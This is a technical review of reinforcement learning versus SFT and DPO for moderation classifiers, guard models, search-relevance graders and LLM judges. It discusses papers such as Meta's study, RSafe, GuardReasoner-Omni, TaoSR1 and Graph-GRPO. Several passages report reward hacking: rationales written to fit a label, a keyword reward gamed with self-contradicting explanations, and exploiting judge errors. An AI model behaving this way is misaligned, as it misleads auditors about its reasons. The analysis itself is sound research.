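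Wrong annotations do less damage under GRPO than under SFT. In the earlier example of 40 wrong labels among 1,000, the wrong labels supplied 45% of the push on a well-trained SFT model. Under GRPO with groups of eight, they would supply about 1%, because the model almost never outputs the wrong label that would earn the reward. For the same reason, the model also learns very little from very hard posts with correct labels, such as those it gets right only 1% of the time.

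RL adds little for a classifier that outputs only a label. The softmax already gives *p*, the probability of the correct label, so sampling provides no new information, and the update is an SFT update with less weight on the hard posts. RL is more useful when the model writes a rationale, because sampling then shows which of the model's own lines of reasoning lead to the correct label.

### RL also favours common labels

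Suppose the task has two labels, "incitement" is correct for 5% of posts, and the model gives every post a 5% probability of incitement. SFT would leave this calibrated model unchanged. Reinforcement learning would push it towards never outputting "incitement", because that earns the most reward. The plain policy gradient on the shared log-odds of "incitement" is 0.05 × 0.0475 − 0.95 × 0.0475, or −0.04, and the GRPO gradient in very large groups is −0.20.

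A similar problem arises with disputed posts. If 60% of annotators call a kind of post "derogatory", the model earns the highest reward by giving that label every time. SFT on the same labels would instead train it to give "derogatory" a probability of 60%. RL can therefore improve the model's classifications while making its probabilities less useful for setting a threshold.

In GRPO, multiplying the whole reward on incitement posts by a constant does not give them more weight. The advantage is an output's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. All outputs in a group share one correct label, so a reward of 19 instead of 1 for a correct answer multiplies both the difference and the standard deviation by 19, and the advantage stays the same. The team can multiply the advantage instead, or train on equal numbers of posts from each class.

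### Meta's moderation study

The most detailed study of RL for moderation is Liu et al. (December 2025). It covers three yes-or-no tasks drawn from Meta's production data, which the paper identifies only as Tasks 1, 2 and 3. The main comparison is between versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts text and images, trained with SFT alone, GRPO alone, or SFT followed by GRPO. The RL stage used 661 examples for Task 1 and 200 for Task 3.

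GRPO alone often matched or beat SFT that used tens of thousands of examples. Adding GRPO after SFT on a few thousand examples typically raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 points, but the gain shrank as the SFT set grew. Liu and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to heavy SFT tying the model to learned patterns and leaving it less room to explore. A simpler possibility is that, with a larger SFT set, the model had already learned much of what it would have learned from RL.

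The comparison favours RL in that Liu and colleagues chose high-quality RL examples, sampled in the same way as their ground-truth data. If the much larger SFT sets had noisier labels or a different mix of posts, part of RL's apparent efficiency comes from better data. SFT on the same 661 examples would be a fairer baseline.

RL also needed fewer labels but more computation. Results improved sharply when training reached 2.4 billion tokens and levelled off between 4.8 and 9.6 billion. Liu and colleagues measured 4,600 tokens per second per GPU on Task 2, and at that rate 2.4 billion tokens would take about 145 GPU-hours. That can still be worthwhile, since they report that a few thousand expert labels usually take several months to collect.

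Liu and colleagues also found that more outputs per post helped, especially on Task 1:

| Outputs per post | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The paper doesn't name the measure, but it is probably recall at 90% precision. The jump from 0.31 to 0.65 would fit a task with many hard posts, where small groups rarely contain a correct output. The fall to 0.55 may be noise, because this measure is unstable.

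Batch size mattered as much. On Task 1, recall at 90% precision rose from 0.18 with a batch of 128 to 0.81 with 1,024 and 0.85 with 2,048, and remained at 0.85 with 4,096. If batch size is measured in outputs rather than posts, a batch of 128 in groups of 64 covers only two posts, so each update would depend on very little data. Liu and colleagues recommend a batch size of at least 1,024.

On Task 2, RL after SFT raised the accuracy of a single output from 72% to 82%. A vote among 32 SFT outputs reached only 77%, so RL did more than train the model to reproduce the vote's result. Liu and colleagues treat the share of posts with at least one correct output in several attempts as a loose upper bound on what RL can achieve. This bound is not very informative with two labels, because random guessing would also be right at least once in 32 attempts on almost every post.

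### When the rationale stops mattering

When Liu and colleagues rewarded only the final label, rationales shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some stated only the verdict. The reward did not require any reasoning. Measured factual errors also fell, but mainly because shorter texts contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

Models trained with GRPO alone increasingly ignored the instructions. Models that had gone through SFT first kept the format but made more unsupported claims, writing plausible rationales to fit the label. These rationales could mislead an auditor about why the model flagged a post.

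Liu and colleagues responded by combining four equally weighted rewards: one each for the correct label, the format, a rationale of the desired length, and reasoning that meets a rubric. Another language model or a human annotator checks specific steps of the reasoning against the rubric. In a profile-matching task, for example, they check whether the reasoning compares the two profile images correctly. For the community-centre post, they could check whether the rationale identifies who "they" are and uses the thread.

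| Rewards on Task 1 | Qwen3-8B, F1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Label, format, length and rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The rubric raised both precision and recall in both models, so a lower threshold alone can't explain the gain. The intervals are wide, though. For Qwen3-8B, they run from 0.38 to 0.60 without the rubric and from 0.51 to 0.71 with it. On Task 3, where the rubric's answers could be checked against human annotations, adding the rubric raised PR-AUC by 4%.

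A rubric also lets a post contribute to training when all eight verdicts are wrong, as long as the rationales meet different parts of the rubric and so receive different rewards. The model then learns to reason better on a post it still gets wrong, which may eventually produce a correct output. It could also learn to satisfy the rubric while keeping the wrong verdict. The extra judging takes a lot of compute, and Liu and colleagues say that the judge's capacity limits how many outputs they can sample.

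### Are always-wrong posts worth keeping?

Liu and colleagues also claim that dropping the always-wrong examples consistently improves training. They sorted the Task 1 examples by sampling Qwen3-8B six times and ran GRPO on different subsets.

| Training examples | Reported number | F1 | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Mixed and always right | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Always right | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
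| Mixed | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The results don't support the claim. Dropping only the always-wrong examples lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.86, with overlapping intervals. The improvement came when they also dropped the always-right examples. They didn't test the mixed and always-wrong examples together, so the results don't show whether the always-wrong examples add anything once the always-right ones are gone.

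The subset counts don't add up either, probably because of the error noted earlier in the number of always-right examples. More puzzlingly, Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 0.87 here but at most 0.61 in the reward experiment on the same task. The two experiments probably used different test sets or settings, so their scores aren't comparable.

Still, 61 mixed examples did about as well as all 677, as expected from the arithmetic of groups. This also suggests a way to label fewer examples. With two possible labels, an example is mixed whenever the model's outputs disagree, and a team can detect that before anyone labels it. The team could run the model several times on each post in a large unlabelled pool and send only the posts with conflicting outputs to expert annotators. It would miss the posts that the model gets wrong every time, so it should also label a random sample of the rest.

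*BLM-Guard* (2026), a system for moderating video advertisements, does the opposite of what Liu and colleagues recommend. It samples four outputs for each training example and, if all four are wrong, keeps the example as a hard case for GRPO. Four failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve an example. A model that gets an example right 10% of the time will get it wrong four times in a row 66% of the time, and a larger group during training would often contain a correct output. Whether to keep such examples therefore depends on the group size and on whether someone has checked their labels.

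The Meta study did not test DPO. The 61 mixed examples would have been ideal for it, because each has at least one right and one wrong output from the same model.

### RSafe on unfamiliar categories

In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL helps a guard model handle harms outside its training categories. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 10,000 public examples, half of them harmful, without SFT first. The prompt lists 18 safety categories and asks for step-by-step reasoning. The reward depends on the output's format and final verdict. Each group has only four outputs, and the paper's formula subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

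RSafe averaged an F1 of 0.82 over six public test sets, compared with 0.70 for the prompted model and 0.71 for a version without the guided reasoning. More than half of the gain over the prompted model came from XSTest, where F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.82. GuardReasoner-8B, which was trained with SFT on over 127,000 examples and then with DPO, also averaged 0.82. RSafe used far fewer examples and no rationales from GPT-4o, although the two started from different base models.

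Zheng and colleagues tested unfamiliar categories with WildGuardTest, a dataset that was not part of RSafe's training data. Some WildGuardTest prompts are adversarial, meaning they disguise a harmful request.

| Model | F1, all prompts | F1, adversarial | F1, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.772 | 0.609 | 0.872 |
| RSafe | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.845 |
| RSafe with the test's categories in its prompt | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.899 |

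With its usual categories, RSafe only tied with Llama Guard, doing better on adversarial prompts and worse on ordinary ones. It led clearly only when given the test's own categories, which the models it was compared with did not receive. RSafe's 18 categories come from widely used benchmarks, so some of the supposedly new harms were probably familiar.

The WildGuardTest results also leave out the prompted Qwen model and an SFT model trained on the same 10,000 examples. They therefore don't show how much of the ability to follow new categories Qwen already had, or whether RL generalises better than SFT. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's reasoning ability limits RSafe, and that the user has to know which categories to specify.

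*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. It runs GRPO under specific policies, so an image that breaks one policy may be acceptable under another, and claims that this stage lets the model generalise across policies. CoPE used SFT alone for the same purpose, training on the same posts under contradictory policies.

### RL-trained guard models in 2026

GuardReasoner used DPO on hard samples. In the related *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used GRPO to train guard models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that judge text, images, video and audio. They first ran SFT on 181,000 examples with rationales from larger models, then GRPO only on examples where the SFT model gave mixed verdicts.

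Their reward adds half a point each for correctly judging the user's prompt and the response. It subtracts a penalty for long rationales only if both verdicts are right. The table lists F1 on each task and average output length.

| Training | 3B, prompt | 3B, response | 3B, tokens | 7B, prompt | 7B, response | 7B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 85.34 | 71.46 | 278 | 85.35 | 71.81 | 280 |
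| SFT, then GRPO without the length penalty | 86.19 | 71.43 | 281 | 86.05 | 73.05 | 280 |
| SFT, then GRPO with the length penalty | 86.20 | 72.77 | 177 | 86.39 | 72.85 | 177 |

GRPO raised the average F1 of the two tasks by about one point at both model sizes. GuardReasoner's DPO stage added 0.7 to 1.0 points. The tests differ, so these results don't show which method is better, but neither method added much after SFT on well over 100,000 examples. Zhu and colleagues don't report a run that continues SFT on the same hard examples.

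Without a length penalty, Zhu and colleagues' rationales stayed at about 280 tokens, whereas Meta's collapsed in length under an accuracy reward. One possible reason for the difference is the KL penalty, which Zhu and colleagues included and Meta left out. The 177-token outputs are about 36% shorter than SFT's with no loss of F1, so some shortening is harmless and saves computing time in production.

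Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, used RL to correct a model that flagged too many harmless inputs. The model, GuardAdvisor, gives a label and an explanation, which the system adds to the user's request as advice for the chat model. With more SFT data, its accuracy rose on harmful inputs and fell on harmless ones. They then ran GRPO on data not used for SFT.

| Training | Accuracy on harmless inputs | Accuracy on harmful inputs |
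|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0% | 97.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO with one new harmless dataset | 75.2% | 96.0% |
| The same with seven new datasets | 87.5% | 84.3% |
| The same with balanced categories | 95.1% | 86.0% |

On the 8,774 test inputs, the final model made about 1,490 fewer errors on harmless inputs than the SFT model and about 360 more on harmful ones. Much of this could be a shift in the threshold, as with the DPO results on polarized posts. However, balancing the categories improved results on both harmless and harmful inputs, which a threshold shift alone would not do. This fits the earlier calculation, in which RL was sensitive to the mix of labels.

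The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because each step also changed the training data. SFT on the new harmless datasets might also have reduced the false alarms. The measure is close to the training objective too, because a language model checks whether the label is right and the explanation consistent both to assign the reward and to grade the test. Any mistakes in these checks that GuardAdvisor learned to exploit could raise its test score.

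Huang and colleagues had first tried a reward based on matching keywords, which took less compute. But the model could score well by labeling an input "harmful" while giving reasons it was harmless. They replaced the keyword reward with the language-model judge, which gives a reward only if the output has exactly one label, the label is correct, and the explanation agrees with it.

They also found that harmless RL data resembling the SFT data produced near-perfect rewards in training but worse accuracy on harmless test inputs. A model that has already learned its training posts mostly produces groups in which every output is right. Holding back some labelled data for the RL stage, preferably from different sources, avoids this problem.

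### What fresh samples offer over fixed pairs

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes on-policy learning, which uses the current model's own outputs, from off-policy learning, which uses outputs from elsewhere. Off-policy data can teach the model something it would not yet produce reliably, while on-policy data shows the errors it makes.

Preference pairs sampled from the SFT model start out close to on-policy, but become less so as training changes the model. Suppose the pairs for the community-centre post teach the model to stop ignoring the thread, but it then starts to confuse "derogatory" with "incitement". The fixed pairs may contain no example of that mistake. GRPO would sample it, give it no reward and make it less likely. GRPO also doesn't need anyone to choose a rationale, and the model stops learning from a post once it always gets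 the label right.

Sampling new answers during training cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. If the model doesn't recognise a coded phrase, every answer in its GRPO groups may be wrong, while a single annotated explanation in an SFT set could teach it the meaning. Fixed preference pairs are also easier to inspect, because a team can read the chosen rationales before training and remove those that reach the right label for a bad reason. GRPO generates its rationales during training, so a team can't screen them beforehand.

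The biggest drawback is the amount of computation. By the earlier rough count, SFT takes three units per example and DPO eight. GRPO takes at least one unit to write each output and three to train on it, so a group of eight takes about 32 units and a group of 64 about 256. A KL penalty or a rubric judge adds more. Writing the outputs is also slower than this count suggests, because the model produces rationales one token at a time. For a post that the model labels correctly 2% of the time, 85% of the groups of eight would contribute nothing to the update, although a program can skip the training step for those groups.

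A compromise that takes less compute is to run DPO in rounds, sampling new pairs from the latest model before each round. The pairs then reflect the model's current errors more closely, and the team can still read them before training. Some teams run GRPO after DPO.

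## Systems that trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

Dong and colleagues trained TaoSR1 to grade Taobao's search results, using SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. One of its grades is about as rare as incitement on the example platform, and they published scores for that grade after each stage.

### Four grades and four kinds of difficult search

The four grades are excellent, related, mismatch and irrelevant. The test set contains roughly 70,000 human-labelled pairs from Taobao's search logs, though the counts for the four grades add up to 77,380. Half the pairs are excellent, 36% are mismatches and 9% are irrelevant. The remaining 5% appear to be related, judging by the order in which the paper lists the grades.

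Dong and colleagues chose four kinds of search that word matching handles badly. A search with a negation, such as "short sleeves that don't stick to hair", names something the shopper wants to avoid. A search for a cheaper alternative to Miu Miu contains the brand's name, but Miu Miu's own products are the wrong result. Some searches are questions, such as which medicine can make hair black. Others need outside knowledge, such as which paint can bear the weight of a car.

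### What each stage did

For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct grade and wrote rationales in five steps: understanding the search, understanding the product, comparing their categories, comparing their attributes and choosing the grade. Taobao's full rulebook was too long for the prompt, so annotators tagged each example with the factors that decided its grade, and a program retrieved only the matching rules.

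For DPO, Dong and colleagues sampled five outputs per training example. If some were correct and some wrong, they paired a correct output with a random wrong one, much as GuardReasoner does. If all five were wrong, they asked R1 for an answer and, when it was correct, paired it with one of the model's wrong outputs. This recovered about half of the examples the model never solved, which GuardReasoner would have left out. Given the shares of mixed and never-solved examples, roughly one pair in four would contain an answer from R1. They also added the SFT loss on the chosen outputs, with a weight of 0.5.

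For GRPO, they sampled 16 outputs per example and rewarded the correct grade. They skipped groups whose outputs were all correct or all incorrect, and capped advantages at 2. A single correct output among 16 would otherwise have an advantage of 3.9, so the cap roughly halves what the model learns from a rare success, including a lucky guess.

The table gives F1 scores for models that write the grade before the rationale. The last three rows all start from SFT with rationales.

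| Training | Macro-F1 | Irrelevant | Mismatch | Related | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on labels only | 62.2 | 65.2 | 68.9 | 32.9 | 81.9 |
| SFT with rationales | 60.0 | 57.6 | 72.6 | 27.9 | 81.9 |
| Then DPO | 65.0 | 65.7 | 72.0 | 39.4 | 83.0 |
| Then GRPO | 66.8 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Then DPO and GRPO | 67.1 | 67.3 | 73.2 | 44.9 | 83.1 |

The two rarest grades gained most from DPO. F1 rose by 11.5 points on "related" and 8.1 on "irrelevant", while "excellent" gained about one point and "mismatch" lost 0.7. After GRPO, F1 on "related" reached 44.9, up from 27.9. If precision and recall are similar, the model still misclassifies more than half of the "related" examples.

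A shift towards the rare grades can't explain the whole improvement over label-only SFT. Such a shift usually lowers accuracy, because most of the extra rare labels are wrong, but accuracy rose from 75.0% to 76.9% and F1 rose on all four grades. Some of the gain probably comes from R1's knowledge and the additional training. Dong and colleagues don't report a run that continues SFT on the chosen outputs, so the contribution of the DPO loss is unknown, as it was for GuardReasoner.

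The evidence for running DPO before GRPO is weak. Adding DPO raised macro-F1 from 66.8 to 67.1, and the paper reports no confidence interval or repeated runs. A 1.1-point change in F1 on the "related" grade alone would produce a difference that size, and a recall of 45% on that grade's 3,863 pairs has a standard error of 0.8 points. Dong and colleagues argue that DPO is needed because R1's answers contain knowledge that the model can't find by sampling. If so, that knowledge made little difference to the test score once the model was also trained with GRPO.

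They also argue that repeated sampling showed how much RL could improve the model. When the rationale came first, a single output was correct 67.4% of the time, and at least one of five was correct 81.7% of the time. A single output from label-only SFT was correct 75.0% of the time. This is poor evidence, because five random guesses drawn in the test set's grade proportions would include the correct grade for about 85% of the pairs.

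In a live comparison on 2,000 searches, human raters preferred TaoSR1's results to those of Taobao's existing system. The net preference was 34% for alternatives, 18% for knowledge, 17% for questions and 11% for negations. These figures support the system as a whole, but they don't show which stage of training helped.

### Balanced labels mattered more than difficulty

Dong and colleagues tried four rules for choosing GRPO's training examples. Three kept only examples with success rates in a certain range. The fourth used a wider range and equal numbers of examples of each grade.

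| Success rates kept | Irrelevant | Mismatch | Related | Excellent | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 3.6% | 29.1% | 6.4% | 60.9% | 63.55 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 4.6% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 57.3% | 63.87 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 6.0% | 31.8% | 10.5% | 51.7% | 64.25 |
| 0.01 to 0.9, balanced | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 67.12 |

Macro-F1 varied by 0.7 points across difficulty ranges, while the balanced run scored 2.9 points above the best unbalanced run with much less data. The harder sets also contained more of the rare grades, which could explain even their small gains. All three unbalanced runs scored below DPO alone, so if they started from the DPO model, GRPO made it worse.

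The balanced run also changed the success-rate filter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing. But the result matches the earlier calculation, in which a model trained with GRPO on unbalanced data earns more reward by favouring common labels, a bias that macro-F1 penalises.

This raises doubts about how much of TaoSR1's final gain needed RL. GRPO's reward depends only on the grade, so when the grade comes first, the rationale that follows doesn't affect the reward. On average, then, GRPO trains only the choice of grade, apart from small effects of length and clipping. As explained earlier, RL adds little to SFT in that case. SFT on the same balanced examples might have achieved a similar score with much less compute, but Dong and colleagues don't report that run.

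### Why writing the rationale first hurt

After SFT with rationales, macro-F1 was 60.0 when the model gave the grade first and 51.5 when it gave the rationale first. On the "related" grade, F1 was 27.9 and 19.7, respectively. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that accumulate over the steps of a rationale. If a mistake in any of the five steps always led to the wrong grade, a model that got each step right 92.6% of the time would get the grade right 68% of the time, which is the accuracy they measured.

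SFT gives the model no practice in recovering from such mistakes, because it trains on R1's rationales, not the model's own. R1 also had the correct grade when it wrote them, which may have made this worse. It can write that two categories match because the grade requires it, and a model without the grade can't reproduce that inference. Dong and colleagues observed a related problem in R1's answers for the never-solved examples, where the rationale often contradicted the grade.

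DPO and GRPO train the model on rationales it wrote itself, so they should reduce the damage. DPO raised macro-F1 by 12 points when the rationale came first and by 5 when the grade came first. This shrank the gap between the two orders from 8.5 points to 1.4. After GRPO, the gap was 2.0 points.

Putting the grade before the rationale avoids accumulated errors, but only because the rationale can no longer affect the grade. Writing the rationale then becomes an extra training task. In production, the system reads the probabilities of the grade tokens and doesn't need to write the rationale, which makes the model fast enough for live search.

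Dong and colleagues also built a separate test of 2,000 examples covering reasoning, business rules, general knowledge and use of product details. Grade-first training mainly helped with the rules and product details, and did not substantially improve reasoning. They had also seen encouraging results on some hard searches, including the one for a Miu Miu alternative, when the rationale came first. A model might therefore need to write its rationale first to get the community-centre post right, even if label-first models score higher on average. The paper doesn't break down its offline scores by type of search, so we can't tell from them whether this is true.

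*GenCLS++* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders on a task that also seems to need reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B classifies the purpose of an edit, given two versions of a sentence from a scientific paper. R1 again supplied the rationales. The table gives macro-F1 for three output formats. In the "long reasoning" format, a longer stretch of thinking comes before a short rationale and the label.

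| Training | Label first | Rationale first | Long reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on outputs in the same format | 76.1 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| SFT on rationale-first outputs, then RL | 76.0 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| SFT on labels only, then RL | 84.7 | 84.5 | 83.3 |

Under SFT, the model scored lower the more text it wrote before the label. After RL, the order of text and label hardly mattered, and what the model had learned in SFT mattered much more. In every format, starting RL from a model trained on labels alone gave a better result than starting from one trained on rationales. The rationales also grew shorter during RL, as they did in Meta's moderation study.

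Ordinary SFT on labels alone scored 81.7 when He and colleagues tested it without asking for a rationale. Training with rationales scored lower than this, even when the rationale came after the label. In TaoSR1, too, SFT with rationales after the grade scored 60.0, compared with 62.2 for label-only SFT. The comparison in *GenCLS++* is somewhat biased against rationales, however, because He and colleagues kept a rationale only if R1 had reached the correct label all three times, which would remove many of the hardest training examples.

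The RL model scored only one point higher than the best SFT model for this task, which scored 83.7 with the prompt that suited it. On three other public datasets, RL added 0.7 to 1.4 points. The largest gain was on a Chinese dataset that sorts app descriptions into as many as 120 categories, where macro-F1 rose from 47.9 to 49.3. Accuracy there was 64.9%, so the model still did much worse on some categories than it did overall. He and colleagues also tried DPO, but GRPO and the other on-policy methods all did better.

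### Rewarding parts of a rationale

JD.com, the shopping site whose earlier relevance model used DPO to correct overly generous grades, has since tested GRPO. *Graph-GRPO* (Che, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B to grade search results as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant. The model combines the label-first and rationale-first orders by writing a preliminary label, then a rationale, then a final label. The preliminary label preserves what the model learned from SFT on labels alone, and the final label can still benefit from the rationale.

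They also changed the SFT loss so that long rationales wouldn't dominate it. At each step, the loss includes both labels but only a random subset of the rationale's tokens. This raised macro-F1 from 79.6 to 80.3 on 92,419 test pairs.

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. If a rationale compares the brands correctly but gets the product type wrong, and so reaches the wrong label, GRPO penalises the whole rationale. Graph-GRPO divides the output into seven parts: the final label, a score for how well the product type matches, a score for how well the attributes match, and four descriptions of the search and the product. The label and the two scores each earn 1 if correct and −1 if not. Graph-GRPO then passes part of each reward back to the text that judgement depends on. For example, an incorrect attribute score lowers the reward for the attribute descriptions.

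| Training | Macro-F1 | Precision on irrelevant products | Recall on irrelevant products |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80.3 | 78.0% | 90.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 80.9 | 79.8% | 89.9% |
| SFT, then Graph-GRPO | 81.3 | 80.1% | 90.0% |

Ordinary GRPO wrongly rejected about 800 fewer products than SFT but missed about 290 more irrelevant ones. This is a better trade-off than the ones DPO made on polarised posts, although a shift in the threshold could still explain part of it. Graph-GRPO did slightly better than GRPO on both counts, but Che and colleagues also needed annotations giving the correct values of the two intermediate scores. Adding those scores to ordinary GRPO's reward might have given some of the same benefit. The rarest grade makes up 22% of the test set, so the results don't show how either method would perform on a class that makes up only 5% of the data.

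### Dividing an annotation budget

A team that trains in more than one stage has to decide how to divide its annotation between them. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on a fixed annotation budget, varying the share used for SFT and using the rest for DPO or GRPO. They tested mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness, with up to 15,000 examples and models of up to 14 billion parameters.

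They found a broad range of good splits instead of one clear optimum. For most tasks, splits that kept at least 90% of the best score covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. This range usually widened as models grew, and it also widened when SFT examples cost more than preference pairs. Below 5,000 examples, the results were too noisy to rank reliably.

They therefore recommend testing five splits on the smallest model in the family, keeping those within 5% to 10% of the best score, and using the midpoint of those splits for the large model. When they checked this against their existing runs, the chosen split was within 5% of the large model's best score in 94.3% of cases.

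Suppose the moderation team has $12,000. A labelled post with a written rationale costs $2 and is used for SFT. A labelled post without one costs $1 and is used for DPO or GRPO, where the model writes its own rationales. The macro-F1 scores below are invented results for a small model.

| Share spent on SFT | Posts with rationales | Posts with labels only | Small model's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
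| 0% | 0 | 12,000 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 1,500 | 9,000 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0.68 |
| 75% | 4,500 | 3,000 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 6,000 | 0 | 0.62 |

The best score is 0.68, and 95% of it is 0.646. Splits from 25% to 75% qualify, so the team would choose 50% and buy 3,000 posts with rationales and 6,000 with labels only.

Testing all five splits at the full budget takes 6,000 posts with rationales and 12,000 labels. Even if the team reuses the labels from the SFT posts, that annotation costs $18,000, which is 50% more than the budget being split. The procedure saves computing time on the large model, but it saves annotation only if the team already has plenty of data. A team without that much data could reasonably start with an even split, since a wide range of splits usually works well.

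A 5% tolerance is also generous for a classifier. On TaoSR1's final macro-F1 of 67.1, it would allow a loss of 3.4 points, so DPO alone would count as near-optimal even though GRPO added 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues didn't test classification, where one label can serve as an SFT target, produce a preference pair and determine an RL reward. Savage and colleagues, for example, used the same messages for SFT and DPO. If the model outputs only a label, the team may have little reason to divide its labels between training stages, except to hold some back from SFT so that the RL stage gets fresh examples.

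Which posts the team labels may matter more than the split. A random sample of 9,000 posts would contain only about 450 incitement posts. If 22% of the 6,000 label-only posts gave mixed outputs, as on Taobao, they would yield about 1,300 preference pairs. Labelling mostly posts with conflicting outputs would produce far more pairs for the same $6,000.

### A check from outside classification

A classifier that reads a policy in its prompt sometimes has to follow a rule that contradicts what it learned in pretraining. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied a similar conflict in question answering. They selected 1,089 facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B knew and gave it passages that contradicted them. Before further training, the model followed the passage in 55.8% of the answers that followed either the passage or its memory.

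Averaged over four training runs, two versions of GRPO raised this rate by 0.6 and 1.7 points, and neither gain was clearly different from zero. SFT on conflicting passages raised it by 6.3 points and DPO by 9.2. The order was almost the reverse on Taobao, where GRPO did better than DPO.

The data probably explain much of the difference. DPO trained on 4,500 pairs about conflicts between passages and memory, and the SFT run used mostly examples of such conflicts. Both of those GRPO versions trained on ordinary questions, with a reward for correct answers. They improved at such questions, but the reward did not favour a passage over a memorised fact. Gupta and Gupta therefore describe their results as a comparison of complete recipes, which differ in data and amount of training as well as in objective.

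One GRPO version trained on conflicts and was rewarded for following the passage, but gained only 0.8 points in a single run. In a separate check, the groups for 61% of the training examples were uninformative. A short round of SFT on 200 examples raised the rate by 2.3 points, but that share stayed at about 62%, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points.

DPO also helped more when the test closely matched its training data. On new questions from the dataset that supplied the preference pairs, the rate rose from 58.6% to 96.4%, about four times the gain on the 1,089 facts.

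## Training models to grade other models' answers

An LLM judge is a classifier that scores a language model's answer or picks the better of two, often after writing a critique. Developers use judges to compare models and to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

When a judge compares two answers, the labels "A" and "B" only indicate the position of the better answer in the prompt. Swapping the answers in half of the prompts makes the two labels equally common. The rare cases are unusual kinds of question or error. The hard cases are often pairs in which the worse answer is fluent, is longer, or contains an error that is hard to find.

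Judges also have biases that ordinary classifiers don't. A judge may favour an answer because it comes first or second (position bias) or because it is longer (length bias).

### Two answers and two judgements

Suppose the question is what a jacket cost originally if it costs $40 after a 20% discount. Answer A explains at length that 20% of $40 is $8, so the jacket cost $48. Answer B just says $50, which is correct. The prompt contains the question and both answers, and the preference pair consists of two judgements of them:

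| Chosen judgement | Rejected judgement |
|---|---|
| The discount was 20% of the original price, not of $40. A $50 jacket with 20% off costs $40. B | Answer A shows its working clearly, while answer B gives only a number. A |

The team can sample both judgements from one model and use the known correct verdict to label one as chosen and the other as rejected. *FairJudge* (2026) instead takes the chosen judgement from a stronger judge and the rejected one from the current judge or a weaker one. This brings back the earlier problem of pairs that differ in style.

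### What DPO adds to SFT

Judges were usually trained with SFT when Wang, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce (2024) tested DPO on 680,000 preference pairs in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*. They had Llama-3.1-70B write 20 judgements per prompt, then paired judgements that matched the known verdict with ones that didn't. In 70% of the pairs, the judgements included critiques. Another 15% contained only verdicts, because few of the tokens in a long critique determine the verdict. In the remaining 15%, the model had to reconstruct the answers from a judgement. The loss combined DPO with an SFT term.

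They trained several versions of an 8B judge:

| Training | Choosing the better answer | Yes-or-no judgements | Correlation with reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 82.4% | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2% | 82.8% | 0.66 |
| SFT and DPO, no verdict-only pairs | 76.3% | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| SFT and DPO, no reconstruction pairs | 80.3% | 84.8% | 0.70 |
| SFT and DPO, all pairs | 80.9% | 85.4% | 0.68 |

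The SFT-only run, a control that GuardReasoner and TaoSR1 lacked, makes it unlikely that the SFT term alone caused the 7.7-point gain in choosing the better answer. The verdict-only pairs added 4.6 points, even though the judge wrote critiques in the test. This supports the earlier concern that a long rationale weakens the training signal for the label.

The SFT baseline may be weak, though. Skywork-Critic, another 8B Llama judge, averaged 77.5% on the same seven tests after SFT on verdicts alone. Better SFT might therefore have closed more than half of the gap, although Skywork-Critic's training data were different. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) also found an advantage for DPO. On every dataset compared, its DPO-trained judge, Con-J, outperformed a version trained with SFT on only the correct judgements.

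Wang, Xu and colleagues then used 12,500 examples to specialise their 8B judge in grading answers based on supplied documents. They tried five values of β from 0.01 to 0.7, and the smallest gave the best score on the new task, 55.6%, with little loss on general tests. The original Llama model reached only 45.2% with the same training, so most of the difference came from the earlier judge training.

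### Training on the judge's own correct judgements

A judge can also learn from its own judgements without DPO. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, started with about 20,000 questions and no human preferences. For each question, a model wrote a good answer, then wrote a slightly different question and a good answer to that. The second answer is fluent but doesn't answer the original question, so the first is known to be the better answer.

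They sampled 15 judgements per pair of answers, kept one of the correct judgements at random, and discarded the pair if all 15 were wrong. They then ran SFT on Llama-3-70B with the kept judgements. They repeated the process, using the improved judge to sample new judgements but starting each SFT run from the original weights. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 answer pairs.

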